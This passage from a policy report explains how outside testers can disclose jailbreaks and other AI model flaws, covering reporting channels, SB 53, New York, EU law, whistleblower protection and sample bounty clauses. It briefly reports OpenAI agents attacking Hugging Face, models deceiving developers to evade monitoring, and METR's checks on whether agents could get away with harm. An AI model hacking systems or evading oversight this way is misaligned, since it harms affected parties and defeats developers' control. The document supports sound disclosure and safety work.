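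If nobody replies, the student can write again, ask CERT/CC to contact the company, and publish when her deadline arrives. The 90 days suggested in 2024 is a reasonable starting point, with more time if a developer shows it is working on a fix. She should tell each recipient her plans neutrally, since some programs treat a deadline as a threat. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had published or was about to, even though recipients in the study said this affects which reports they handle first.

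### One form for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues also built FLARE-AI, a free reporting form that can send one report to several organisations. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the normal process and brings up guidance on contacting the authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

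FLARE-AI requires six answers, and a long report can have up to 30. The student names the affected models, and the software suggests developers, coordinators and databases to send the report to. She can choose the recipients or download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI writes each report in a format that other organisations' software can read, so nobody has to retype it. It does not keep a central copy by default.

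The design handles repeated paperwork well, but recipient delivery is "not fully active" in the current demo, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Some organisations have opted to receive reports, but the student should still ask each recipient to confirm that her report arrived.

FLARE-AI doesn't publish reports either, so a flaw reaches the public only if the student or one of the recipients publishes it. The form also can't protect the student's account, override an NDA or make a developer act. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found, and the team used their comments to improve the form. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

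Its suggestions also depend on what the reporter knows. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* quotes project adviser Lauren McIlvenny, who points out that someone who finds a problem in one model isn't checking every other vendor for the same weakness. If the student never tests Meta's agent, she may not think to name it.

### What developers share with one another

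Developers have a private channel for flaws that affect several of them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director Meserole (2026). The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says that all the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and it includes jailbreaks among its examples.

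Although the arrangement is voluntary, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used it to exchange security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories", and that this has supported their safety work. A developer that receives a rival's working jailbreaks can run them against its own models the same day and start on a fix, without waiting for someone to rediscover them. Members can also exchange the dangerous details that a public entry should leave out.

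The FLARE-AI study found little evidence of such sharing, which is compatible with the forum's account because outsiders can't see what members exchange. The public therefore can't check that account. The progress update doesn't include the number of flaws members shared or the number they fixed as a result. It is also unclear how often members pass on reports from outsiders such as the student.

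Governments may learn more than the public does. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers voluntarily briefing agencies, sometimes informally, on preliminary results from internal red-teaming. A flaw could therefore be known to six companies and an agency without appearing in any database. Developers outside the forum, such as xAI and DeepSeek, might never hear of it, and neither might a hospital that uses an affected agent.

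### The calendar flaw, reported in two ways

Suppose the student reports the calendar flaw to each developer separately. She fills in security forms for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which require 17 or 18 answers in total, and then one for CERT/CC, which requires another 13. She sends the reports to two of the developers on day 0. The third rejects hers as out of scope, and she doesn't find the right address until day 30.

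In the other version, she fills in one shared form with six required answers and sends the report to all three developers and CERT/CC on day 0. She removes the public databases from the recipient list for now. The example assumes that every delivery works and that the third developer's staff pass the report to the right team immediately.

The developers need 25, 40 and 40 days to fix the flaw after the right team has the report.

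| | Separate reports | Shared form |
|---|---|---|
| Required answers | 30 or 31 | 6 |
| Third developer's security team gets the report | Day 30 | Day 0 |
| First fix | Day 25 | Day 25 |
| Last fix | Day 70 | Day 40 |
| First day she can publish with every fix in place | Day 70 | Day 40 |

The shared form saves some typing, but the 30 days matter much more because the third developer's customers are still exposed from day 40 to day 70 to a flaw that its rivals have already fixed. If that developer never replied, the student would probably publish on day 90 in both versions.

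If one of the other developers shared the flaw through the Frontier Model Forum on day 5, the third developer could fix it by day 45, even with separate reports. The student might not find out, and she would still be looking for the right address. There would also be no public entry for the flaw.

Once all three fixes are in place, she reruns the attack on each agent. She then publishes a report that gives the products, dates and success rates before and after the fixes, but omits the hidden text. She also sends the report to the AI Vulnerability Database, so that the record doesn't depend on her university keeping her web page online.

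## Finding out what the law requires and whom it protects

No US state or federal AI safety law would have required the three developers to publish the student's calendar flaw. The state laws deal mainly with catastrophes, and they require summaries rather than individual findings. They also stop developers from enforcing some confidentiality terms, but this mostly protects only the developers' own employees. European law protects more people but leaves most of the detail with regulators.

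### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet the computing threshold, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other companies may qualify but not have published their computing figures. A developer that builds a strong model with less computing could fall outside the law.

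The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties. The developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. This report, which can be part of the system card, must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

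The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Information publicly available elsewhere in similar form doesn't count.

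The hypothetical biology jailbreak could therefore affect a transparency report, but the developer would not have to describe it. One sentence summarising the biology assessment might be enough, without the success rate, number of attempts or testing hours. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a private bounty on an unreleased model doesn't trigger a report.

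A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is better than a bounty NDA, which may leave outsiders unaware that anything is missing.

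SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A system card that left out a serious failed test might break this rule. It is unsettled how much a developer can omit before a summary becomes misleading. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

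### What goes only to the state

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

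The public can't obtain any of this through California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. A hospital could learn from it that several incidents had occurred, but probably not whether one involved the model it uses. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments removed that requirement and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

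Most incidents also fall below the reporting threshold, because a critical safety incident usually requires death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. An incident can qualify without such harm if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and it materially increases catastrophic risk.

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. That is unsurprising under the harm tests, since nobody died and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The deception test is harder to apply from outside, because it depends on what the agents did to OpenAI's controls and how much this raised the risk of something worse. But if that attack didn't trigger a report,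 a jailbreak that a tester finds in a bounty almost certainly wouldn't.

California may widen the duty. In November 2026 the governor's office announced recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets independence and transparency standards for them. Neither law gives testers a general right to publish.

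*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53's approach as a way to gather evidence before policymakers commit to stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. This is a reasonable way to start when the technology is changing quickly. But it depends on the state receiving enough information to check those claims, and the report also says that California still needs to ensure this for serious incidents.

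### New York and the federal government

Developers have no duties under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with SB 53.

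The main difference for incident reports is the deadline, which New York will set at 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and share enforcement with the Attorney General, according to Davis Polk. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

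No federal statute requires AI developers in general to publish red-team results or report model flaws. Federal testing of models relies largely on voluntary agreements, such as OpenAI's with CAISI. Public companies must disclose important risks to investors, which could occasionally include a serious model flaw, but securities law doesn't require anything like a system card.

Congress could also override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Trump administration has promoted a single federal framework in place of separate state rules. Anyone who bases a contract on a state law should allow for the possibility that it will be pre-empted.

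### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

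Under Article 55, providers of these more powerful models must carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The act does not require them to publish the test results. The only document about the model that every provider must publish is a summary of its training content, which does not cover jailbreaks.

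In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives more detail, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model's risks and safeguards. They publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

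The code's deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model is five days. The Hugging Face attack looks much closer to that category than to anything in California's definition.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
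|---|---|---|---|
| Who has most of the duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What is public | Risk framework and a summary of tests for each model | Risk framework and model reports, largely on California's pattern | Training-content summary, and under the code some risk summaries |
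| What goes only to an authority | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Incident reports | Full model reports and incident reports |
| Grounds for removing material | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Largely as in California | Effectiveness of safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

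### Whom whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower protection bars an employer from punishing certain people for reporting certain problems to certain recipients. It can also make a confidentiality clause unenforceable for those reports. A tester needs to check that the law covers the person reporting, the problem and the recipient, because a covered person who tells a recipient the law doesn't cover may have no protection.

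SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent a "covered employee" from making a protected report. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For a report to be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists, outside evaluators or the public.

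It is unclear how many employees this covers. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might be limited to part of the safety team. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency. Violations of SB 53 now count, so an employee can report a misleading system card without having to prove a risk of 50 deaths.

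Contractors have less protection than employees because the California Legislature removed them from the bill and the state's general law covers only employees. LawAI notes that companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, so the law leaves out many of the people most likely to find a dangerous flaw. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat her as an employee, but someone who enters a bounty program on weekends has a much weaker case.

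The table compares the main protections.

| Law | People | Subjects | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, some people inside the company |
| California's general law | All employees | Suspected violations of law | Government bodies and some people inside the company |
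| New York's general law | Employees and individual contractors | Suspected violations of law and substantial, specific dangers to the public | Supervisors and public bodies |
| US trade-secret law | Any individual, including contractors | Suspected violations of law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence |
| US securities rules | Anyone | Possible securities violations | Securities and Exchange Commission |
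| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, self-employed people and others in a work-related context | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, authorities and, under some conditions, the public |

The federal trade-secret rule, from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects a person from liability under trade-secret law. It doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, so it may not fully protect a tester whom a developer sues over an NDA. The securities rule is clearer, since it bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a report to the commission. It would help a tester who had evidence that a listed developer had misled investors about its safeguards, but most jailbreaks don't involve securities.

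Legal protection may not deter a large company from retaliating. California's labour authorities can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost it much more, because courts can award damages. They can also temporarily block a dismissal. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

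### The outside tester who wants to tell the public

Suppose the tester who found the biology jailbreak took part in a private bounty from her home in California. The developer tells her the flaw isn't serious and refuses to fix it. She thinks customers should know, but her NDA covers all findings.

SB 53's ban on silencing contracts doesn't help her, because she isn't an employee. She could still use the state's reporting portal, since Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites members of the public as well as developers to report critical safety incidents confidentially. But her jailbreak has hurt nobody, so it probably isn't a critical safety incident. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review hers, and it would not publish her account either way. SB 53 also doesn't specify whether a developer could sue her for using the portal. A court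 might well refuse to enforce an NDA against an honest report to the state, but she would be relying on general contract law and the judge's view of the public interest.

If the developer had lied about the jailbreak in its transparency report, the red-teamer would have a suspected violation of law to report. Federal law would protect her from trade-secret claims if she told the Attorney General in confidence, but not if she published the same information in a blog post.

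A tester in the EU is more likely to be able to speak publicly. The whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and contractors, and agreements can't waive its protections. Someone who has reported a breach to the authorities can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach effectively.

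She would still need a breach of the AI Act, and a working jailbreak doesn't prove one, because a developer can test a model properly and still miss something. She would also have to show that she found the jailbreak in a work-related context, which is easier for a contracted expert than for a hobbyist who enters a bounty. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a professional tester who earns part of her income from bounties meets this requirement.

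The EU code of practice has a rule closer to the deadlines in software security. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators meet several conditions, such as not endangering the public and following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure must not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after the company learns of the findings. It can allow a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk.

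The 30-day limit is a promise to regulators in a voluntary code, and an evaluator probably couldn't enforce it in court herself. It appears in a passage about giving evaluators access to models already on the market, so it may not cover pre-release contracts or private bounties. But an evaluator negotiating with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can point out that the company has already accepted the limit for some outside testing.

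### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Whistleblower law also does little to protect an employee who talks to an outside evaluator. This became a practical concern on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation.

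OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers because it had lost trust in them. The company wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

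The researchers published a joint letter on 8 October and gave separate accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

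The three also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology publication. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have been the right person to talk to METR and still have shared something he shouldn't have. OpenAI could also have applied a vague policy strictly because it disliked what he shared. To judge between them, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages to METR and how the company had treated similar cases. OpenAI had published none of these when the three released their letter, and had not given its specific reasons. So it remains unproven that the three broke the policies or that OpenAI dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

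Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees under SB 53 because of their safety work. The law would protect an employee who told the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger. It might not protect one who told METR the same thing, even if OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, because METR is a private organisation and not one of the recipients listed in the law. That employee's best defence would be that the company had authorised the conversation, which depends on its internal rules.

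Evaluators need to talk with researchers inside the company because they can only request records they know about. A researcher can explain that a data set covers only half the relevant period, that a draft misinterprets a figure, or that another team ran a better test. METR's correction on chain-of-thought training at Anthropic, for example, came after METR asked for details and staff looked again. A contact who fears losing her job may answer only the exact questions asked, and the evaluator might never notice what she left out.

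In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask why it had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested. METR and Redwood could check OpenAI's answer to the second question against their own requests, but they couldn't use those requests to discover useful records that nobody had mentioned to them.

### Five disclosures under the law

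The table applies these rules to five examples as of December 2026. "Forbidden" here means that a contract forbids the disclosure and no law clearly overrides it.

| Disclosure | Category | Reason | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer releases a new frontier model in California and publishes a summary of its catastrophic-risk tests | Required | SB 53 | How much detail the summary needs |
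| A member of the developer's safety team in California tells the Attorney General that the summary is false | Protected | SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law override an NDA | Very little, if she has reasonable cause to believe it |
| The student with no NDA publishes the calendar flaw after the fixes, without the hidden text | Permitted | She has no duty of confidentiality | Whether her testing broke the terms of service, unless the developers offer a safe harbour |
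| A contracted red-teamer in California tells the Attorney General that the summary is false | Probably permitted | Federal law blocks trade-secret claims over confidential reports of suspected violations | Whether the developer could enforce the NDA, since California's whistleblower laws leave out contractors |
| A bounty participant whose NDA covers all findings tells the public that the biology jailbreak works | Forbidden | The NDA applies, and US whistleblower laws don't protect her announcement | In the EU, whether the directive or the code's 30-day limit would cover her |

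## Writing terms that withhold dangerous detail and still leave a record

Only an NDA stops the bounty participant from telling the public that the biology jailbreak works, and the developer could have written that NDA differently. But developers have some good reasons for secrecy and are unlikely to accept terms that ignore those reasons. Each reason justifies withholding only part of what a tester knows, and most weaken with time.

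### How much secrecy each reason supports

Once a working biology jailbreak is online, anyone can copy it and it can't be taken back. If it helps one capable person make a weapon, many people could die. This risk justifies keeping the exact prompt from the public for as long as it or a close variant works on any model people can use, which could be permanently for open-weight models.

The general method deserves some protection too. Suppose an attacker knows of 20 attack families, only one of which gets past a certain filter, and each takes 50 hours to try properly. Trying them in random order will take 525 hours on average. If a public entry names the right family, the attacker will need only 50. An entry that says only that a jailbreak exists saves no time. This supports delaying publication of the method by some months, and publishing the number of findings with little or no delay.

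Publishing details of a flaw before the developer fixes it can also help attackers more than customers. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT agent vulnerabilities within one business day, while a flaw that requires retraining could take months. A 90-day limit on withholding details, with one possible extension, would cover most cases. This reason for withholding them doesn't apply once the fix works or if the developer decides not to make one.

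Testers may also see trade secrets, such as an unreleased model or the design of a filter. Anthropic gave this reason when a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in METR's November report. In the company's reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called the removed information highly commercially sensitive and declined to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that withholding the information makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

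Anthropic's case for confidentiality is fairly strong for evidence about how it does research. It is much weaker for a bounty, because a rival learns almost nothing useful from knowing that testers found six jailbreaks. The existence of an unreleased model also stops being secret once the model is released. Training methods and filter designs may stay valuable for longer, perhaps two or three years, so a contract could protect them separately.

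The risk of leaks depends on who is testing. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's outputs, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Someone working on a bounty from home can't match these controls, so a developer could reasonably show her less, which is better than showing her everything and forbidding her to discuss any of it.

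The last reason is that a developer might cancel its bounty if testers could publish freely, and the public would lose the fixes as well as the record. Nobody knows how many developers would do this, but Anthropic's recent agreements suggest that a developer may grant access even without control over what is published. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did neither. Under the arrangement it announced in October, it gave METR much more access and, according to EconoTimes, no longer kept a veto. This shows that such terms are possible, but it is weaker evidence of what a bounty participant can expect.

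Disclosure could also discourage developers from looking hard for problems. METR acknowledged this risk when it proposed wider transparency about training and internal models, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. A company that publishes six flaws may look worse than a rival that never ran a bounty. Publishing the testers' hours next to the findings can reduce this problem by showing readers which companies searched for flaws.

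Secrecy also hinders safety research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing and verifying AI companies is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If she is right, a trusted reviewer's verdict on secret evidence is a poor substitute for letting many experts debate it. Jailbreaks are easier to measure because testers can count how often one works. A developer can therefore publish much of the evidence from a bounty without publishing an attack.

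### Seven layers of a finding

These reasons apply differently to different parts of a finding. The table lists suggestions for who should see each part and when. The periods are judgement calls, and a developer who needs longer to fix a flaw might reasonably ask for more time.

| Layer | Who should see it, and when | Harm from release | Harm from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | The public, when testing starts, or at release for an unreleased model | Very little | Nobody knows to ask for the result |
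| Number and severity of findings | The public, within 30 days after testing ends | Some encouragement to attackers, and embarrassment | Readers may assume that testers found nothing |
| Type of flaw | The developer at once, and the public after a fix or 90 days | Directs attackers to a weak safeguard | Customers can't tell whether the flaw affects them |
| Affected versions | The developer at once, customers when they can act, and the public after a fix or 90 days | Shows attackers which version to choose | People keep using a vulnerable version |
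| Fix status | The public, with the totals and after each change | "Open" tells attackers that there is still something to find | Nobody outside can press for a fix |
| General method | Affected developers and government institutes at once, and the public after 180 days | Shortens an attacker's search | Other researchers can't study or build on it |
| Exact prompts | Affected developers and government institutes, through a secure channel | Anyone can copy them | Rivals can't test their own models |

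Some details reveal more together than separately. If a developer announces one open flaw and adds a filter for uploaded files the same week, attackers can guess that the flaw involves uploaded files. It would make sense to publish only the number and severity of flaws before they are fixed, and the type and affected versions together afterward.

Withholding prompts also helps prevent "data contamination", which the UK AI Security Institute mentions alongside misuse in its summary of Canada's guide for evaluators. If test prompts are on the internet, a later model may learn from them in training and then score well on that test without being any safer in general.

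Someone still has to keep the prompts. If the tester must delete her copy and the developer loses its own, nobody can settle a later dispute or rerun the attack on a new model. California makes large developers keep unredacted versions of their safety documents for five years, and a bounty program's terms could set the same period for prompts.

### Terms that developers and evaluators already use

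METR has published a recommended process for developers to work with it to inform the public about loss-of-control risk. On alignment, METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. The process also covers control, meaning whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside the company.

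In both of its November reports on Anthropic, METR wrote that the company could redact any non-public information. Anthropic describes the October arrangement slightly differently. According to EconoTimes, the company can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls within them. Such categories help little if the company can interpret them broadly. Anthropic has named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its other evaluators. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

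Anthropic has most clearly adopted METR's current terms. Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted publication notice in the pilot that led to the Frontier Risk Report. METR tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what developers must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

At least one organization, SecureBio, uses the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators in July. OpenAI issued its own guidance for independent evaluators in May, which aiflow (2026) describes as covering tests of capabilities and safeguards and the validity of those tests. Shared methods would make results easier to compare, but testers also need permission to publish the results.

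Developers have tended to treat outside assessment as optional. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies can use outsiders "where appropriate", for example to confirm a claim about a safeguard or to add expertise. These documents all address evaluators, so anyone writing terms for a private bounty has to adapt them.

### Seven sample clauses

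A lawyer would need to adapt these clauses to the program and the country. The clauses use plain words because testers should be able to understand what they are signing.

The definition of confidential information matters most, since the other clauses depend on it.

> Confidential information means prompts, outputs and instructions that would help someone repeat an attack; details of unreleased models, safeguards or training that the developer has marked confidential; and other people's personal data. It does not include public information, methods the tester knew before joining, or the program totals.

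A developer will probably object that it can't mark everything in advance, because testers find things nobody expected. The terms could let it mark further items within ten working days of receiving a report, but only if they fall into a fixed list of categories. If the two sides disagree about a category, someone other than the developer should decide.

The next clause replaces publication approval with publication notice.

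> The tester will send the developer any text about the program 14 days before publishing it. The developer may point out errors and remove confidential information. It may not otherwise change, delay or stop the text.

The likely objection is that a tester may misjudge what would help an attacker. The clause partly addresses this by letting the developer remove such details, but a nervous developer may want more time. The tester could accept 30 business days, the limit that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accepted for some outside testing under the EU code of practice. She could also let an independent biosecurity expert make a binding decision about dangerous passages.

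An end date prevents the developer from keeping a finding secret by never closing the report.

> The tester may publish the type of flaw, the affected versions and the success rate once the developer fixes or declines to fix the flaw, or 90 days after the report, whichever comes first. The developer may extend the 90 days once, by up to 60 days, if it gives a written reason. The tester may publish the general method 180 days after the report. Exact prompts and dangerous outputs stay confidential as long as the prompts, or close variants, work on a model in use. Marked trade secrets stay confidential for three years.

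Developers can fairly reply that a filter may need several attempts and that paraphrases may still get through. A tester could accept 180 days, or even a year, for the first date, but she should be more reluctant to give up a fixed date.

Redactions are easier to judge if readers can see them.

> If the developer removes confidential information, the published text will mark each removal and give the reason: public danger, security, trade secrets, privacy or a legal duty. The tester may state whether the removed material affected her conclusions.

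Anthropic did something similar in its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, where it gave a reason in a footnote for each of five redactions. METR (2026) found that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. An outsider could make that correction only because Anthropic had given a reason for each passage. A developer may object that the position of a redaction reveals what was removed, and METR has itself found some redactions hard to describe safely. In such cases, the developer can instead state the number of redactions and the reason for each in a list at the end.

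The promise to publish totals should apply whatever the result, because a developer that can choose will make its silence hard to interpret.

> Within 30 days after testing ends, and every six months in an ongoing program, the developer will publish the number of active testers, their approximate hours, the number of reports, the number of accepted findings at each severity level and how many it has fixed. It will first send these totals to every tester. If it misses the date, testers may publish the totals.

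Here the developer will worry about headlines, especially if its rivals publish nothing. It could give ranges, such as "5 to 10 findings", or send exact figures to an independent body that publishes them for several companies at once. Ranges are still useful as long as zero has its own category. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and a common set of totals would help with that too.

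A right to report to authorities matters most for contractors and bounty participants, whom US whistleblower law protects poorly.

> Nothing in this agreement stops the tester from giving any information to a regulator, the police, a court or her own lawyer. She does not need permission and does not have to tell the developer. She may also warn another developer whose product appears to have the same flaw.

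A developer may fear that an agency will leak a working jailbreak, or that a tester will contact an unsuitable agency abroad. Naming the authorities and a secure way to reach them would address most of these concerns. The sentence about other developers will be harder to get accepted, since it lets a rival learn about the flaw early. If the developer refuses that sentence, the tester could ask it to warn the other developers itself within seven days and to confirm that it has done so.

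The last clause separates payment from silence.

> The developer will pay for a finding within 30 days of accepting it. The developer may not reduce, delay or reclaim the payment because the tester publishes something this agreement allows, reports to an authority or refuses to sign further terms.

A developer will want to penalize a tester who takes the reward and then posts the prompt, and it can keep the right to reclaim the reward in that case alone. For outside evaluators, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a more ambitious option, in which leading AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. An evaluator would then depend less on the company it was testing, though AI companies would still collectively fund the work.

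A bounty applicant is unlikely to get all seven clauses. She should probably ask first for the right to report to authorities, which a developer would be embarrassed to refuse, and then for an end date. The totals help the public more than they help her, so regulators and evaluators may have to press for them.

### A bounty with 40 testers and 6 findings

Suppose a developer called Larkfield runs a private biology bounty under these clauses from 1 June to 31 July 2026. Its 40 testers try to get the model Larkfield 4.1 to answer ten forbidden questions. They submit 23 reports, and Larkfield accepts six as findings.

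Larkfield publishes the totals by 30 August. On 29 October, 90 days after the last report, it publishes a fuller notice.

| Item | Public notice, 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Program | Private biology bounty, 1 June to 31 July 2026 |
| System | Larkfield 4.1 on the company's own servers, with all production safeguards on |
| Testers | 40 active testers, about 1,900 hours in total |
| Terms | Payment for each accepted finding, under an NDA that anyone can read on the company's website |
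| Reports | 6 accepted findings, 9 duplicates, 5 that staff could not reproduce and 3 about answers that company policy allows |
| Severity | Larkfield's ratings, with any disagreement by the finder |
| Removed for public danger | Exact prompts and outputs for all findings, and general methods until 180 days after each report |
| Removed for security | Type of flaw, versions and success rate for finding E, until 17 December |

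| Finding | Severity | Type of flaw | Date of report | Success before the fix | Status and latest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Critical | Universal jailbreak | 19 June | 14 of 20 runs | Fixed 7 August; 0 of 300 runs, by the finder |
| B | High | Jailbreak on six questions | 24 June | 11 of 20 runs | Fixed 7 August; 0 of 100 runs, by the finder |
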